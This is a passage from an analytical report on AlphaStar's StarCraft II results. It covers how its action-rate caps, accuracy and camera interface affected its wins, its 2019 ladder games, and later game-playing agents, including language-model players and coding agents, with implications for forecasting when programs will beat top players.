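AlphaStar's limits allowed it to save up actions for short bursts. Oriol Vinyals explained after the broadcast that DeepMind had capped the agents at 600 APM over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. An agent could issue 50 commands in five seconds, and the caps did not prevent it from issuing most of them within one second. DeepMind had based the caps on human statistics, but human peaks include many repeated keystrokes, so a program that reaches the same peak with useful commands is doing far more than the person.

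### What a few dozen commands can do in a fight

Suppose ten identical units fight ten others, each with 100 hit points and 10 damage a second. Side A orders all its units to fire at the same enemy, so it deals 100 damage a second and kills one enemy every second. Side B spreads its fire evenly. B has ten units firing in the first second, nine in the next, and so on, so before its last unit dies it deals

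10 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 550 damage

That is 55 damage to each of A's units, and each can take 100, so A loses none of them while destroying the whole opposing army. A competent amateur can give the ten targeting commands this takes in ten seconds, which is a rate of 60 actions a minute, or 120 if the player has to reselect the group each time.

If B also concentrates its fire and neither side does anything else, the two armies destroy each other. A can still win by pulling back each unit once it has lost 80 hit points and returning it a second later behind the others, where B can't reach it. Each time, B has to start again on a fresh unit. Suppose one of A's units is always away from the fight. A then deals 90 damage a second and takes 1.11 seconds to kill each of B's units, or 11.1 seconds to kill all ten. In that time B deals about 10 × 1.11 × 55 = 611 damage. Seven withdrawn units absorb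 560 of it, and an eighth takes the remaining 51 and survives, so A again loses no units.

This takes many more commands. A person needs two for each new target (select the group, click on the enemy) and four to pull a unit back and return it (select the unit, send it away, select it again, send it back). A withdraws units most often at the start, while most of B's units are alive. In the first five seconds, A picks five targets, pulls back five units and returns four of them. That takes 28 commands, a rate of 336 APM.

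The timing is difficult too. B's ten units take a threatened unit's last 20 hit points in a fifth of a second, which is less than a typical human reaction time. So the player has to start withdrawing the unit before it is in danger, and then click on the right unit in a moving crowd.

A program that can select a unit and give it an order in a single action needs 14 actions for the same five seconds. If three such fights happen at once in different parts of the map, it needs 42, within AlphaStar's cap of 50. A person would need 84 commands, a rate of over 1,000 a minute, plus camera movements between the fights.

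### Bursts in the replays

Korzekwa examined 15 replays of tournament games between humans to find out how fast professionals give commands in a fight. He recorded each player's highest five-second peaks and took further readings during battles. Professionals frequently reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. The higher combat readings often included clicks that had no effect or orders to build units, and he could not say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 once those were excluded. One player won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

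In each of its wins over Komincz, AlphaStar peaked at just under 500 actions per minute (APM) or higher during combat. Korzekwa found 14 times when it averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds in combat, and six when it averaged more than 500 for longer than five seconds. Its commands were accurate and included no redundant clicks.

In the battle that probably decided the second game, AlphaStar's units advanced in a tight group, avoided exposed positions and shot the most vulnerable enemies first. Some used an ability that lifts enemy units off the ground and disables them. Once most of Komincz's army was dead, AlphaStar attacked his workers. It kept up production at its base throughout.

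Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that it probably won through speed. His method was rough, because he judged by eye which moments counted as combat and his software sometimes placed events a few seconds off. But he had asked StarCraft fans to name exceptionally fast players, so his sample should overstate an ordinary professional's speed, and AlphaStar was still faster.

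Aleksi Pietikäinen published a harsher critique soon after the matches. According to *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong forum discussion of his article, he found that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five-second periods and 1,500 for fractions of a second. He wrote that the fastest human can't sustain more than 500 for longer than a second or two.

Pietikäinen's figures for AlphaStar are about twice Korzekwa's and appear to break DeepMind's cap, probably because the game's own counter counts some commands several times, while the cap applied to the program's actions. For the version of AlphaStar that played on the ladder in 2019, DeepMind states that one action can count as up to three in the game. If the same was true in December 2018, a program at its cap of 600 actions per minute (APM) could have shown up to 1,800 on the game's counter. The bursts of 1,000 APM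 therefore don't prove that DeepMind misreported its limits. Pietikäinen's figure for humans is too low for play in general, since professionals often reach 550 to 600 APM for five seconds, but it's about right for combat.

Boing Boing reports that Pietikäinen also accused DeepMind of failing to limit AlphaStar to what a human can physically do, and of most likely knowing this. He blamed the human games AlphaStar first learned from, because copying them taught it to make redundant clicks that would have used up a strict limit on actions. He said DeepMind therefore had to allow more actions, and in battle AlphaStar could use all of them for effective commands.

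Vinyals confirmed part of this when he said the agents often repeated move commands needlessly. A program can waste clicks in quiet periods and still use its allowance well in a fight. A commenter on LessWrong overlooked this difference in timing when they objected that a click is either redundant or effective, so redundant clicking can't explain superhuman control.

A later experiment suggests that DeepMind could have avoided the problem, because a program trained on human games did not need the high caps used in December. Vinyals and colleagues tested a network that had only imitated people and found that a limit of 22 actions in five seconds did not affect its performance. That limit ignored duplicate actions, so repeated clicks didn't use it up.

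### Reaction time, accuracy and the camera

Reaction time probably mattered less than bursts of rapid actions. David Silver, one of AlphaStar's developers, broke the 350-millisecond reaction time down into three parts. The agent looked at the game every 250 milliseconds on average, its network took about 50 to choose an action, and communication with the game took another 50. If the looks are evenly spaced, an event waits between 0 and 250 milliseconds for the next one, depending on when it happens. The average wait is then 125 milliseconds and the average response takes 225, close to a person's typical 250. Uneven spacing makes the average longer, since more events fall into the long gaps.

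The agent chose how long to wait between looks, however, so it could look more often when a fight began, and an overall average can't rule out very fast responses in battle. Yet in the ten-unit example, even a 225-millisecond response comes too late to save a unit with 20 hit points left. A program has to anticipate, as a person does, but it has the advantage of receiving every visible unit's exact health as a number.

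Accuracy was a clearer advantage. AlphaStar gave its orders by unit identifier and map coordinates, so it never clicked on the wrong unit or missed a key. One commenter on Korzekwa's essay pointed out that this would leave the program ahead even if both sides made the same number of effective actions in combat. A person who wants to pull three wounded units out of a group of twenty has to find them on the screen first.

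The December agents also didn't have to move a camera. DeepMind argued that they still focused their attention much as people do, because they switched between areas of the map about 30 times a minute, similar to Komincz and Wünsch. But a human player needs at least one command for each switch and a moment to take in the new view, while AlphaStar needed neither and kept receiving information about the rest of the map. Vinyals said that games took about 1,000 actions without camera movements and two to three times as many with them, which would mean that half to two-thirds of the actions in the longer version were camera movements.

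DeepMind found that agents with and without a camera had almost equal internal ratings. That comparison tested only the effect of how the agents saw the map, not whether bursts of accurate commands had won the December games.

### Whether deciding or clicking limits a human

In the discussion of Korzekwa's essay, a former Grandmaster player and coach argued that the dispute over APM was misguided. He wrote that people can press keys and click fast enough to control individual units, as they show when they switch needlessly between groups, but in a real fight they can't work out quickly enough what each unit should do. Good players have learned to recognise thousands of situations and respond to them in milliseconds, he argued, and AlphaStar responds faster still. He compared it to a chess program that beats a human in a speed game by finding better moves in the time available, not by moving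 the pieces faster.

The replays support part of this argument. Komincz's peak speed in the second game was higher than AlphaStar's, so he could move his fingers fast enough. But at that peak he was alternating between two keys, which takes no aim, while pulling back a wounded unit requires an accurate click on a moving target. The scripted battles of 2011 are also evidence against the coach's view, because people who tried to copy them by hand knew what each unit had to do and still failed. However, those scripts ran at many times AlphaStar's speed.

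The replays alone can't show whether slow decisions or slow aiming kept humans below AlphaStar's rate of about 500 actions per minute in combat, because either would produce the human peaks that Korzekwa measured. A commenter in *Did AlphaStar just click faster* suggested playing StarCraft at a tenth of normal speed, as the equivalent of slow chess. A human win would then show that time pressure had mattered, but not whether the extra time had helped with deciding or with clicking. Players could test these separately by rehearsing a single fixed battle until they knew every command in advance, then trying to carry it out by hand at full speed.

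The coach also objected to treating unit control as less than real skill. He argued that each small movement has a reason, and that fast, precise execution is much of what separates professionals from amateurs. He is right that execution counts if the forecast is only about who wins, because speed also counts when human players compete for a championship.

Other contributors replied that the game's designers had balanced its units around how well humans can control them. A large group of immortals normally beats a large group of stalkers, so a player who sees immortals should build something other than stalkers. In one December game, AlphaStar used stalkers to attack an army of immortals from several directions at once and won. Its control was good enough to overcome the usual counter, and a program that can do this has less need to learn which units to build.

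The live game that Komincz won in January fits this reply. He won by repeatedly landing immortals from a flying transport. One contributor noted that the agent sent three oracles after the transport, although oracles can't shoot at flying units, and that a single phoenix, which can, would have been enough to destroy it.

Players also disagreed about how AlphaStar chose its fights. In the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one player argued that the professionals had repeatedly misjudged which side would win an engagement, while AlphaStar understood the two armies better. Another wrote that when two equally skilled people loaded the replays and took over just before each fight, the side with the professional's army usually came out ahead. If so, AlphaStar was right to fight, but only because it would be controlling the units itself.

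This is the most direct test anyone proposed, because it holds the armies fixed and changes only who commands them. Its result comes from a forum post, which is weak evidence, but the test would be easy to repeat on all ten games. After the matches, Komincz also named AlphaStar's mechanics as the reason for its victories, and said it had won every fight in which the two sides had similar numbers of units.

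His account also shows why speed can't be the whole explanation. AlphaStar had to manage its economy well enough to enter those fights with as many units as one of the world's best Protoss players. The programs that lost to Song Byung-gu in 2017 never did this, even though their speed was unlimited. AlphaStar's decisions probably kept it even with the professionals until the fights, and its control then won most of them.

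The match report that opens *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* describes some AlphaStar decisions that would look questionable coming from a human professional, such as building more workers than its mineral fields could use efficiently. The extra workers may have been a mistake that good control compensated for, or they may have been a sound choice, because a player with spare workers loses less income when an opponent kills a few.

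Much of the anger was about what DeepMind had claimed. In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young called the program remarkable and accepted the conditions of the match, but objected that DeepMind had made it sound as though AlphaStar played with human-like limits on speed and perception. That criticism holds up because DeepMind based its conclusion on average action rates, an average delay and a comparison of camera settings, none of which measured what happened in the decisive seconds of a battle.

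### Tighter limits and the experiments of October 2019

For the 2019 ladder games, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera and allowed it at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, compared with 50 in December. Camera movements counted towards the limit. The ten-unit fight described above needs 14 actions in its first five seconds, so the program could still control one such fight perfectly. Two at once would exceed the limit, since they would need 28 actions, not counting camera movements, and three would need 42.

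Vinyals and colleagues compared the program's effective actions per minute on the ladder with those of human players:

| Race | AlphaStar, mean | Humans, mean | AlphaStar, 99.9th percentile | Humans, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar now acted slightly more often than people on average and had lower peaks. Both differences were the reverse of those in its matches against Komincz. The human peaks still include held-down keys, so we can't tell from the table whose bursts were more useful. In ladder replays from players who believed they had faced AlphaStar, the highest peak Korzekwa saw was 380 APM, outside combat.

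Its other physical limits were also closer to a person's. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action, and the agent waited 370 milliseconds on average before looking again. By the same calculation as before, it took at least 295 milliseconds on average to respond to an unexpected event. Inside the camera view, it chose targets on a grid of 256 by 256 points, which made it less accurate than a human with a mouse. It could still select any set of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do only with groups they have assigned to keys in advance.

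Wünsch wrote that this version felt very different from the one he had played. He described its control as excellent and precise, but not beyond what a human could in theory achieve, and said it no longer noticed everything when he attacked in several places at once. He was by then on the team and an author of the paper, so he was not an independent judge. Komincz, who had also advised DeepMind, said the new limits made for compelling games and that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

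The same paper contains the most systematic test of how the action limit affects AlphaStar. The team trained agents under different limits in a simplified setting, with only Protoss against Protoss, one map and a shorter training run. It then rated each agent on about 11,000 games against a fixed set of other agents. A program that never acts has a rating of zero by definition, and the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat has a rating of 603.

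The paper converts a rating difference d into a chance of winning with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)). The usual chess formula has 10 in place of e, which gives the stronger side a higher chance of winning for the same rating difference. The last two columns show each agent's expected win rate against the agent with the standard limit, under both formulas.

| Limit, relative to the standard | Actions per minute | Rating | Win rate, paper's formula | Win rate, chess formula |
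|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | 27% | 9% |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | 42% | 33% |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | 50% | 49% |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | 50% | 50% |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | 42% | 32% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 41% | 30% |

Halving the standard limit, from 264 actions a minute to 132, barely weakened AlphaStar. It could evidently still do nearly everything it had learned to do at the higher limit, which supports DeepMind's view that it did not depend on a high action rate. Only tighter limits weakened it substantially, by 121 points at a quarter of the standard and 395 points at a tenth.

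Surprisingly, agents that were allowed more actions were weaker. A program with no limit can still play slowly, so in principle it should do at least as well as a limited one. The paper suggests that these agents may have spent their training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. If so, an agent that can win many of its training games through unit control learns less about what to build and when to attack.

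The experiment doesn't show that speed was unimportant against Komincz. The fast agents played against other programs, which also had precise control, while a human can't match a burst of 50 accurate commands. The agents' ratings also combine the effect of the limit during training with its effect during play. To isolate the effect during play, DeepMind would have had to test one finished agent against professionals under several limits. Although 11,000 games are enough to measure one trained agent precisely, another agent trained under the same limit might have been noticeably stronger or weaker.

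In the camera experiment, networks that had only imitated human games beat the built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time without a camera and 87% with one. In the chess formula, this is a difference of about 220 rating points, more than the difference between the standard action limit and a quarter of it. But these networks had not played practice games, where they could have learned to use the camera well. In the January comparison, agents with and without a camera had trained further and were almost equal, which suggests that practice removes much of the handicap, at least against other programs.

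### How a speed limit should change a forecast

AlphaStar's ten wins out of ten are much stronger evidence about how it would do without a limit on control speed than about how it would do with one. Suppose that before the matches a forecaster saw a 30% chance that AlphaStar's decisions were already as good as a top professional's. If they were, AlphaStar might win 95% of its games with its superior control, and so win all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. If its decisions were weaker, it might still win 85% of its games with the same control, and so win all ten about 20% of the time. After the 10–0 result, the forecaster should raise the 30% to about 57%.

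At human speed, AlphaStar might have won only 40% of its games if its decisions were weaker. It would then have won all ten about once in 10,000 attempts, so a perfect score would have raised the forecaster's probability that its decisions were excellent from 30% to more than 99%. The win rates are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values. Superior control made a perfect score likely whether or not the decisions were excellent, so the score was much weaker evidence of their quality.

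If a forecasting question sets no limit on control speed, AlphaStar's wins therefore count almost fully as evidence. Someone who had expected a program to consistently beat top players in 2022 should have moved the date to 2019 or 2020. The remaining doubt would mostly concern other races, other maps and opponents who have time to study the program. If the question requires human speed, the forecaster should have moved the date less and kept a wider range.

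DeepMind's ratings give a rough estimate of how much the limits weakened AlphaStar. DeepMind rated the agents that beat Komincz at nearly 7,000 on the ladder's scale. The Protoss agent of October 2019, which had a camera and the tighter action limit, was rated 6,275 in games against people. If the limits accounted for the whole difference, they lowered AlphaStar's rating by about 700 points, enough for the faster of two otherwise equal players to win 89% of the time. This estimate is probably too high, because the 7,000 figure came from an internal scale on which the type of camera agent that lost to Komincz also exceeded 7,000. The later agent also had to face all three races. But it had trained for 44 days instead of 14, which may have offset some of the limits' effect.

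After ten more months of work, the restricted program had still not reached the level that DeepMind had estimated for the faster one. A forecaster could reasonably have added a year or more for a limit of this kind, provided that a laboratory kept working on the problem. Without that work, the program's decisions would stop improving and it would never reach that level.

A forecast should also take into account the kind of speed limit. A cap on average APM should hardly change the forecast, because it would have made no difference in December, when AlphaStar's average was already below both players'. A cap on actions within five seconds should change it more, because it restricts the bursts that Korzekwa measured. The exact size of the cap matters less, since AlphaStar was equally strong with 132 and 264 actions a minute.

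One contributor to the discussion of Korzekwa's essay proposed limiting accuracy as well, by making the program move a simulated mouse with the momentum of a human arm. Another expected that the program would learn to play much as before and would only need more computing power. If that is right, a forecaster who knows a laboratory's budget could account for the mouse by adding training time. But if even a well-trained program kept missing its targets in a crowded fight, it would have to win with better decisions, and the forecast date should be much later.

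## AlphaStar on the public ladder and the StarCraft agents that followed

In the summer of 2019, the version of AlphaStar with a camera interface and a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds had its main test on the European ladder. DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each of the three races, and each network played against all three on the same maps as other players. This was a much broader test than the matches of December 2018, which covered one matchup on one map.

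### Ninety games at Grandmaster level

Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players received notice in July that they could opt in for a chance to play AlphaStar. DeepMind hid which accounts were AlphaStar's. It tested the program at three points in its training. The network trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84% of active players. After 27 days of league training, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days DeepMind placed it above 99.8% of active players.

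The final networks played 30 games each. Vinyals and colleagues give these results:

| Race | Wins–losses | Win rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25–5 | 83% | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18–12 | 60% | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18–12 | 60% | 5,835 |

The Terran and Zerg networks had the same record but different ratings because the Terran network played stronger opponents. In Blizzard's model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a rating lead of 144 points, so the Terran network's opponents must have averaged roughly 5,900 and the Zerg network's about 5,700. The Protoss network's 83% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 550 points, which also puts its opponents near 5,700.

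Thirty games leave a lot of uncertainty. A program with an even chance of winning each game would win 18 or more out of 30 about 18% of the time. The standard error of the ratings is about 130 points for Terran and Zerg and 155 for Protoss. Luck could easily explain the order of the two weaker networks, but it less easily explains the 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg. There is even less evidence on individual matchups. The Protoss network played Terran players only four times, winning every game, and the Terran network won four of its eight games against Protoss.

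DeepMind's claim that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players puts about 180 European players above it, and Scientific American's figure, the top 0.15%, puts 135 above it. Fortune reports that Oriol Vinyals told reporters that probably 50 to 100 players worldwide could still beat it. A worldwide count should be larger than 180 because it includes the other regions. Vinyals may have been thinking of the Protoss network, since the 99.8% has to hold for the two weaker networks as well. His figure was an informal estimate, and DeepMind didn't check it by having AlphaStar play those people.

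Researchers disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he hadn't expected a program to be "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft for another couple of years. David Churchill, the tournament organiser who had predicted in 2017 that a program would beat professionals within five to ten years, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

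### From Grandmaster to beating the best

Most of AlphaStar's ladder opponents were probably weaker than it was. Its rating is therefore good evidence of how it did against strong amateurs and minor professionals, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against a champion. If a champion's rating were 500 points above the Protoss network's, Blizzard's formula implies that the champion would win 81% of single games and 95% of best-of-five matches. The Protoss network would have to gain about 640 points to win 60% of its games against that champion, and the Terran and Zerg networks would have to gain more.

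Anonymity also protected the program. Ladder players who don't know they are facing it can't prepare for it, and may never meet it again after one game. The program lost this protection during the test of the 27-day version. After 50 games, players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they also saw actions that a human would find extremely difficult or impossible. DeepMind stopped that test while the program's rating was still rising, and switched accounts regularly in the next one.

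This was a reasonable way to compare AlphaStar with people who played normally. But it removed the conditions in which visitors had beaten OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program in 2017, when they knew they were playing a machine and could try one trick after another.

The games AlphaStar lost suggest that such tricks existed. Raza Sekha, one of the three best players in the UK, described one in the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*. A player built an army entirely of flying units, and AlphaStar didn't adapt and lost. Sekha found this interesting because weaker players are usually the ones who play so strangely. A program that had learned what each unit is good for should have built units that can shoot upwards. Joshua Hayward, then the UK's top player, studied AlphaStar's Zerg games and thought it often made inefficient strategic decisions but executed them very well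 and did many things at once.

DeepMind's training method may explain part of this. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a critique based on the 90 replays and a small reproduction of the program, identifies three uses of human games. The network first learned to imitate them. Then, before a training game, the system picked a human replay with the same race and map, and the program lost reward when its build order and unit counts differed from that player's. A further penalty discouraged it from straying far from the original imitation network's choices.

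DeepMind relied on human games because random exploration was unlikely to succeed. David Silver compared the search for new strategies to looking for a needle in a haystack, because many steps towards a good strategy look bad when the program first tries them. Liu objects that the same rewards discouraged the program from inventing strategies. They may also have made it worse at changing plan when an opponent did something human players rarely do.

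AlphaStar also seems to have made much less use of scouting than a good human would. Vinyals and Dario Wünsch reportedly said in an interview that it looked for a few particular buildings, such as the lair, which gives a Zerg player access to more advanced units, and changed its play when it found them. A prepared opponent could exploit this repeatedly by choosing a strategy that relies on buildings the program doesn't check.

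### How much speed remained in the ladder games

Liu also measured control speed in the Protoss network's 30 games. Its opponents averaged more actions per minute than it did (247 to 200) but fewer effective ones (154 to 182). At one moment in a game against another Protoss player, the human was making 461 actions per minute, 48 of them effective, while AlphaStar was making 221, all of them effective.

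Liu then argues that the real difference was larger. Camera movements made up half of the human players' actions and about a third of AlphaStar's, partly because many people move the camera by pushing the mouse against the edge of the screen, and each push counts as an action. Excluding camera movements, he finds that AlphaStar issued 124 effective commands a minute, 58% more than its opponents' 78.

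This probably removes camera movements twice. DeepMind states that the game's own action counter doesn't include them, and if the count of effective actions also leaves them out, there were none to subtract. AlphaStar's advantage would then be the difference between 182 and 154, or about 18%, which is much smaller than the one Liu reports, although averages don't measure bursts in battle.

Liu's criticism of the camera is stronger. The camera hid most details of enemy units outside a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, but AlphaStar could always see and select its own units anywhere on the map. Liu calls this a "fake camera". A human player has to move the camera to check on a distant army, and meanwhile can't see what is happening elsewhere.

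AlphaStar's accuracy may also have affected its strategy. Liu thinks it chose some very aggressive tactics only because it could defend itself perfectly while its army was away. If so, some of its success still depended on control that humans can't match, even though its action rate looked human. Liu proposes a cap on effective actions, such as 15 in any five seconds. In DeepMind's experiments, agents were equally strong with half the standard action limit, which suggests that a cap alone would not weaken the program much, though imperfect aim might weaken it more.

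### Five games against a champion

AlphaStar came closest to a match against the best player in early November 2019, when visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, queued to play it, as *Take That, Humans!* reports. One player was Joona Sotala of Finland, known as Serral, who had won the world championship the year before.

The available account of the score is second-hand. In a forum discussion to which franzji (2019) contributed, a poster cites Wünsch's tweets for a 4–1 win by AlphaStar. Another says Sotala could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys. One poster describes the games as Zerg against Zerg, but another thinks one side was playing Protoss.

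Professionals practise with one hotkey layout until they no longer have to think about it, so an unfamiliar one slows every command and causes mistakes. The missing hotkeys therefore put the human player at a disadvantage at BlizzCon, whereas DeepMind had limited its program to make the ladder games fairer.

Five games is also a small sample. A program exactly as strong as Sotala would do at least this well about 19% of the time, and the same is true of AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. A program that normally won only 20% of games against Sotala would do so less than 1% of the time. The score is some evidence that AlphaStar was not far behind him under those conditions. But we can't tell from it whether the program was stronger than its ladder rating suggested or whether a borrowed keyboard had lowered Sotala's play by several hundred rating points. Finding out would have required a rematch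 in which Sotala used his own equipment and had time to study the replays DeepMind had published.

### Later programs that learned from games

Other laboratories copied AlphaStar's approach with less computing power. The best documented of these attempts is *TStarBot-X*, which ran its main training league for 57 days and shorter experiments for seven days each. Its developers invited four human players to test the agents, two from Grandmaster and two from Master, the league below it. The two Grandmasters played remotely against an agent on a rented server with one graphics chip, and the connection added to the agent's delay.

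The players praised the program's economy, which one called "professional", as well as its variety of strategies and its placement of Overlords, the slow flying units that Zerg players use as lookouts. This suggests that league training can teach good economy management on a smaller budget. But tests by four players from the top two leagues can't show that a program is close to professional level. The weakest Grandmaster is far below the champion, and AlphaStar's results show that a program can enter the Grandmaster league long before it reaches the top.

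Some groups made stronger claims. In 2020 the Chinese company inspir.ai reported that its program SCC had beaten Grandmasters in test matches and professionals at a live event. Live events leave time for only a few games. A program that is only as strong as its opponents has a one-in-sixteen chance of winning two best-of-three matches without losing a game, and neither opponent gets much chance to learn from the first defeat. In 2023 researchers at Tencent described their program, ROA-Star, as superhuman and said it had needed far less computing power than AlphaStar. To be superhuman in the sense of winning consistently, it would have to beat players of Sotala's rank over many games after they had studied it.

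DeepMind's later project, AlphaStar Unplugged (2023), aimed to train agents using only recorded human games. The best of these agents won about 90% of their games against AlphaStar's original imitation network, which was progress in learning from recordings. But that network had ranked above only 84% of players, so beating it doesn't show that an agent could beat a professional.

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a very small project that trained a single network to play the full game on one map. After several days of training, it could compete with some of the built-in opponents. An agent trained only against the Easy opponent also did moderately well against the Hard one. The project used no league or self-play, which the paper leaves for future work.

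### Language models as players

A large language model, which produces text one piece at a time, is badly suited to a game that updates 22 times a second. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) gets around this with TextStarCraft II, an environment that describes the game to the model in words. The model summarises the situation, then picks commands from a list, such as constructing a particular building or starting research. The project also recruited 30 Master and Grandmaster players, some of them professionals, for its experiments, but the games it illustrates are against built-in opponents.

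*Reflection of Episodes* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model learns from its defeats. After each game, the system picks out the moments when play moved from one phase to the next. The model reviews these moments and writes advice, which it receives at the start of the next game. It makes more than 700 decisions in a game of about 20 minutes, or roughly 35 a minute. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, already old by 2025, and it played Protoss against a Zerg opponent.

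| Built-in opponent | Earlier method | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 21 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Very Hard | 0 of 12 | 2 of 10 |
| Elite | not tested | 0 of 6 |

These figures may overstate how good the new method is. Xu and colleagues count up to five consecutive games as one test, which the method passes if it wins any of them. Suppose the earlier method's results are for single games, so that it won half of its games against the Harder opponent. With five attempts per test, it would pass 97% of tests, and it would pass ten out of ten about 73% of the time without learning anything. Against Very Hard, passing two tests in ten corresponds to winning about 4% of single games, if the chance of winning stays the same from one game to the next.

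Elite beat the model every time and is only about gold-league level, so these results are not direct evidence of when a program will beat professionals. They show that an old, general-purpose model could follow a sensible plan for a whole game while making decisions much less often than a human does.

### Coding agents that write StarCraft programs

A language model can write a program to play the game instead of playing it directly, so the model's speed is no longer a problem. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this with coding agents, which are language models that can write files, run commands and test their own work. Each agent started with a description of the game, the raw interface and an empty file. It had no example program and wasn't told how long to work. At the end of the session, the researchers froze the file and ran it, without any help from the model, in 16 games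 on maps and starting conditions the agent hadn't seen.

The results improved quickly from one generation of models to the next. Against the built-in Elite opponent, programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, while those written by its successor, Fable 5, won 59%. Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played Elite 16 times each and won 12, 16 and 16 games. The hardest built-in opponent, Cheater: Insane, has advantages that human players aren't allowed. Fable 5's programs never beat it, but Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games each.

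In one session, for example, an agent's program won a game but needed 46,824 of the 48,000 game steps allowed, or nearly 35 minutes at normal competitive speed. The agent ran the game again while recording more data and found that the program had no enemy buildings in memory, so its army wandered around the map when it tried to attack. The agent added a systematic search by several squads at once, and the next win took 67% fewer steps. The final program won 14 of its 16 games.

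These results matter for forecasts because finding and fixing a fault like this used to take a human programmer. The strength of the opponents is less impressive. TStarBots had already beaten cheating levels of the built-in opponent in 2018, and AlphaStar's imitation network beat Elite in most of its games but still ranked below about 14,000 European players. Nobody has published a rating for Astra's programs against human players, and the programs use the raw interface, so their wins don't show how well they would do at human speed.

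The programs also seem to adapt to the opponent they were developed against. Astra's programs that did well against Elite won at most one of six games against Cheater: Insane, while the best program developed against Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. But built-in opponents don't study replays or invent new plans. A coding agent can play one any number of times and fix whatever goes wrong, while a professional might find a weakness in the finished program and exploit it in every later game.

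There were few sessions, and their results varied widely. After 12 minutes of one session, Astra had a program that won all 16 test games, but it kept changing the program and delivered a version that won 12. That difference may partly be chance, since a program that wins 90% of its games would still win 16 out of 16 about 19% of the time. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that coding agents are improving fast at writing StarCraft programs, but can only guess how far they are from Grandmaster level.

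### Why nobody has shown consistent wins

As of October 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a long series of games in which a program playing at human speed beats the world's best players while those players are free to study it. Laboratories may have found the task too difficult or too expensive, or they may have lost interest.

AlphaStar's clear weaknesses after 44 days of training suggest that consistently beating top players is difficult. It failed to adapt to an unusual army, scouted poorly and relied on human openings. Churchill thought it was vulnerable to any strategy it hadn't seen. More training of the same kind might have raised its ladder rating without fixing this vulnerability, as happened with Go programs that beat everyone who played normally and then lost to an amateur with a prepared trick.

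But AlphaStar was still improving. Between the 27th and the 44th day, the number of European players above it fell from about 450 to between 135 and 180. If the number had kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would have reached one after another ten to fourteen weeks. Two measurements are a weak basis for this calculation, and progress usually slows near the top, but there is no sign in them that the program had reached a limit when DeepMind stopped. DeepMind could have settled this by training for another two months and testing again, but it has published no such run.

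AlphaStar's league used 384 of Google's machine-learning chips for 44 days, or about 400,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, the chips would have cost about $800,000, excluding the ordinary processors that ran the games, failed experiments and salaries. A company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, could have afforded several times that amount. Blizzard also sometimes changes the game's units and maps, so a laboratory that wanted to keep its program at the top would have to keep training it.

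For universities and small companies, cost is a much better explanation. The small 2021 project took days to train agents that could compete with only some of the built-in opponents. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts*, still describe high computing cost as a challenge, despite the attempt to reduce it with TStarBot-X. Their own method only controls units in six prepared battles. Researchers can study that on a modest budget, but such work won't produce a program that beats a champion.

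Loss of interest is the explanation with the most direct evidence. When DeepMind published its ladder results, Silver told the BBC that the laboratory "may rest at this point" instead of trying to match the very best players. According to Scientific American, DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete. It had published in *Nature* and could describe AlphaStar as the first program to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. Beating the champion would have brought more publicity but perhaps little new science. Hayward said it would be disappointing if the project didn't continue.

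Silver's remark doesn't rule out difficulty as a reason for stopping, since a laboratory may also lose interest in a problem that proves harder than expected. DeepMind kept working on Go until its program beat the top-ranked player, but it stopped working on StarCraft while, by its own estimate, at least 50 people were still better than AlphaStar. It probably would have continued if further improvement had looked easy.

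Fortune reports that the trained AlphaStar ran on an ordinary gaming laptop, so DeepMind could have played Sotala again for little more than his fee. The cost of training therefore can't explain why there was no formal match with the existing program. DeepMind had much to lose from such a match, since a defeat would have drawn attention to the weaknesses that professionals had already noticed. The simplest explanation is that DeepMind had achieved enough for its research and didn't expect a convincing win without considerably more work. Other laboratories had less reason to spend the money, because DeepMind had already received most of the credit for reaching Grandmaster level.

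## How the StarCraft forecasts were scored and revised

StarCraft forecasts have been hard to score, even after their dates have passed, because many of them describe matches that nobody has played. AlphaStar's results in 2019 showed that some forecasters were wrong, but didn't settle whether others were right.

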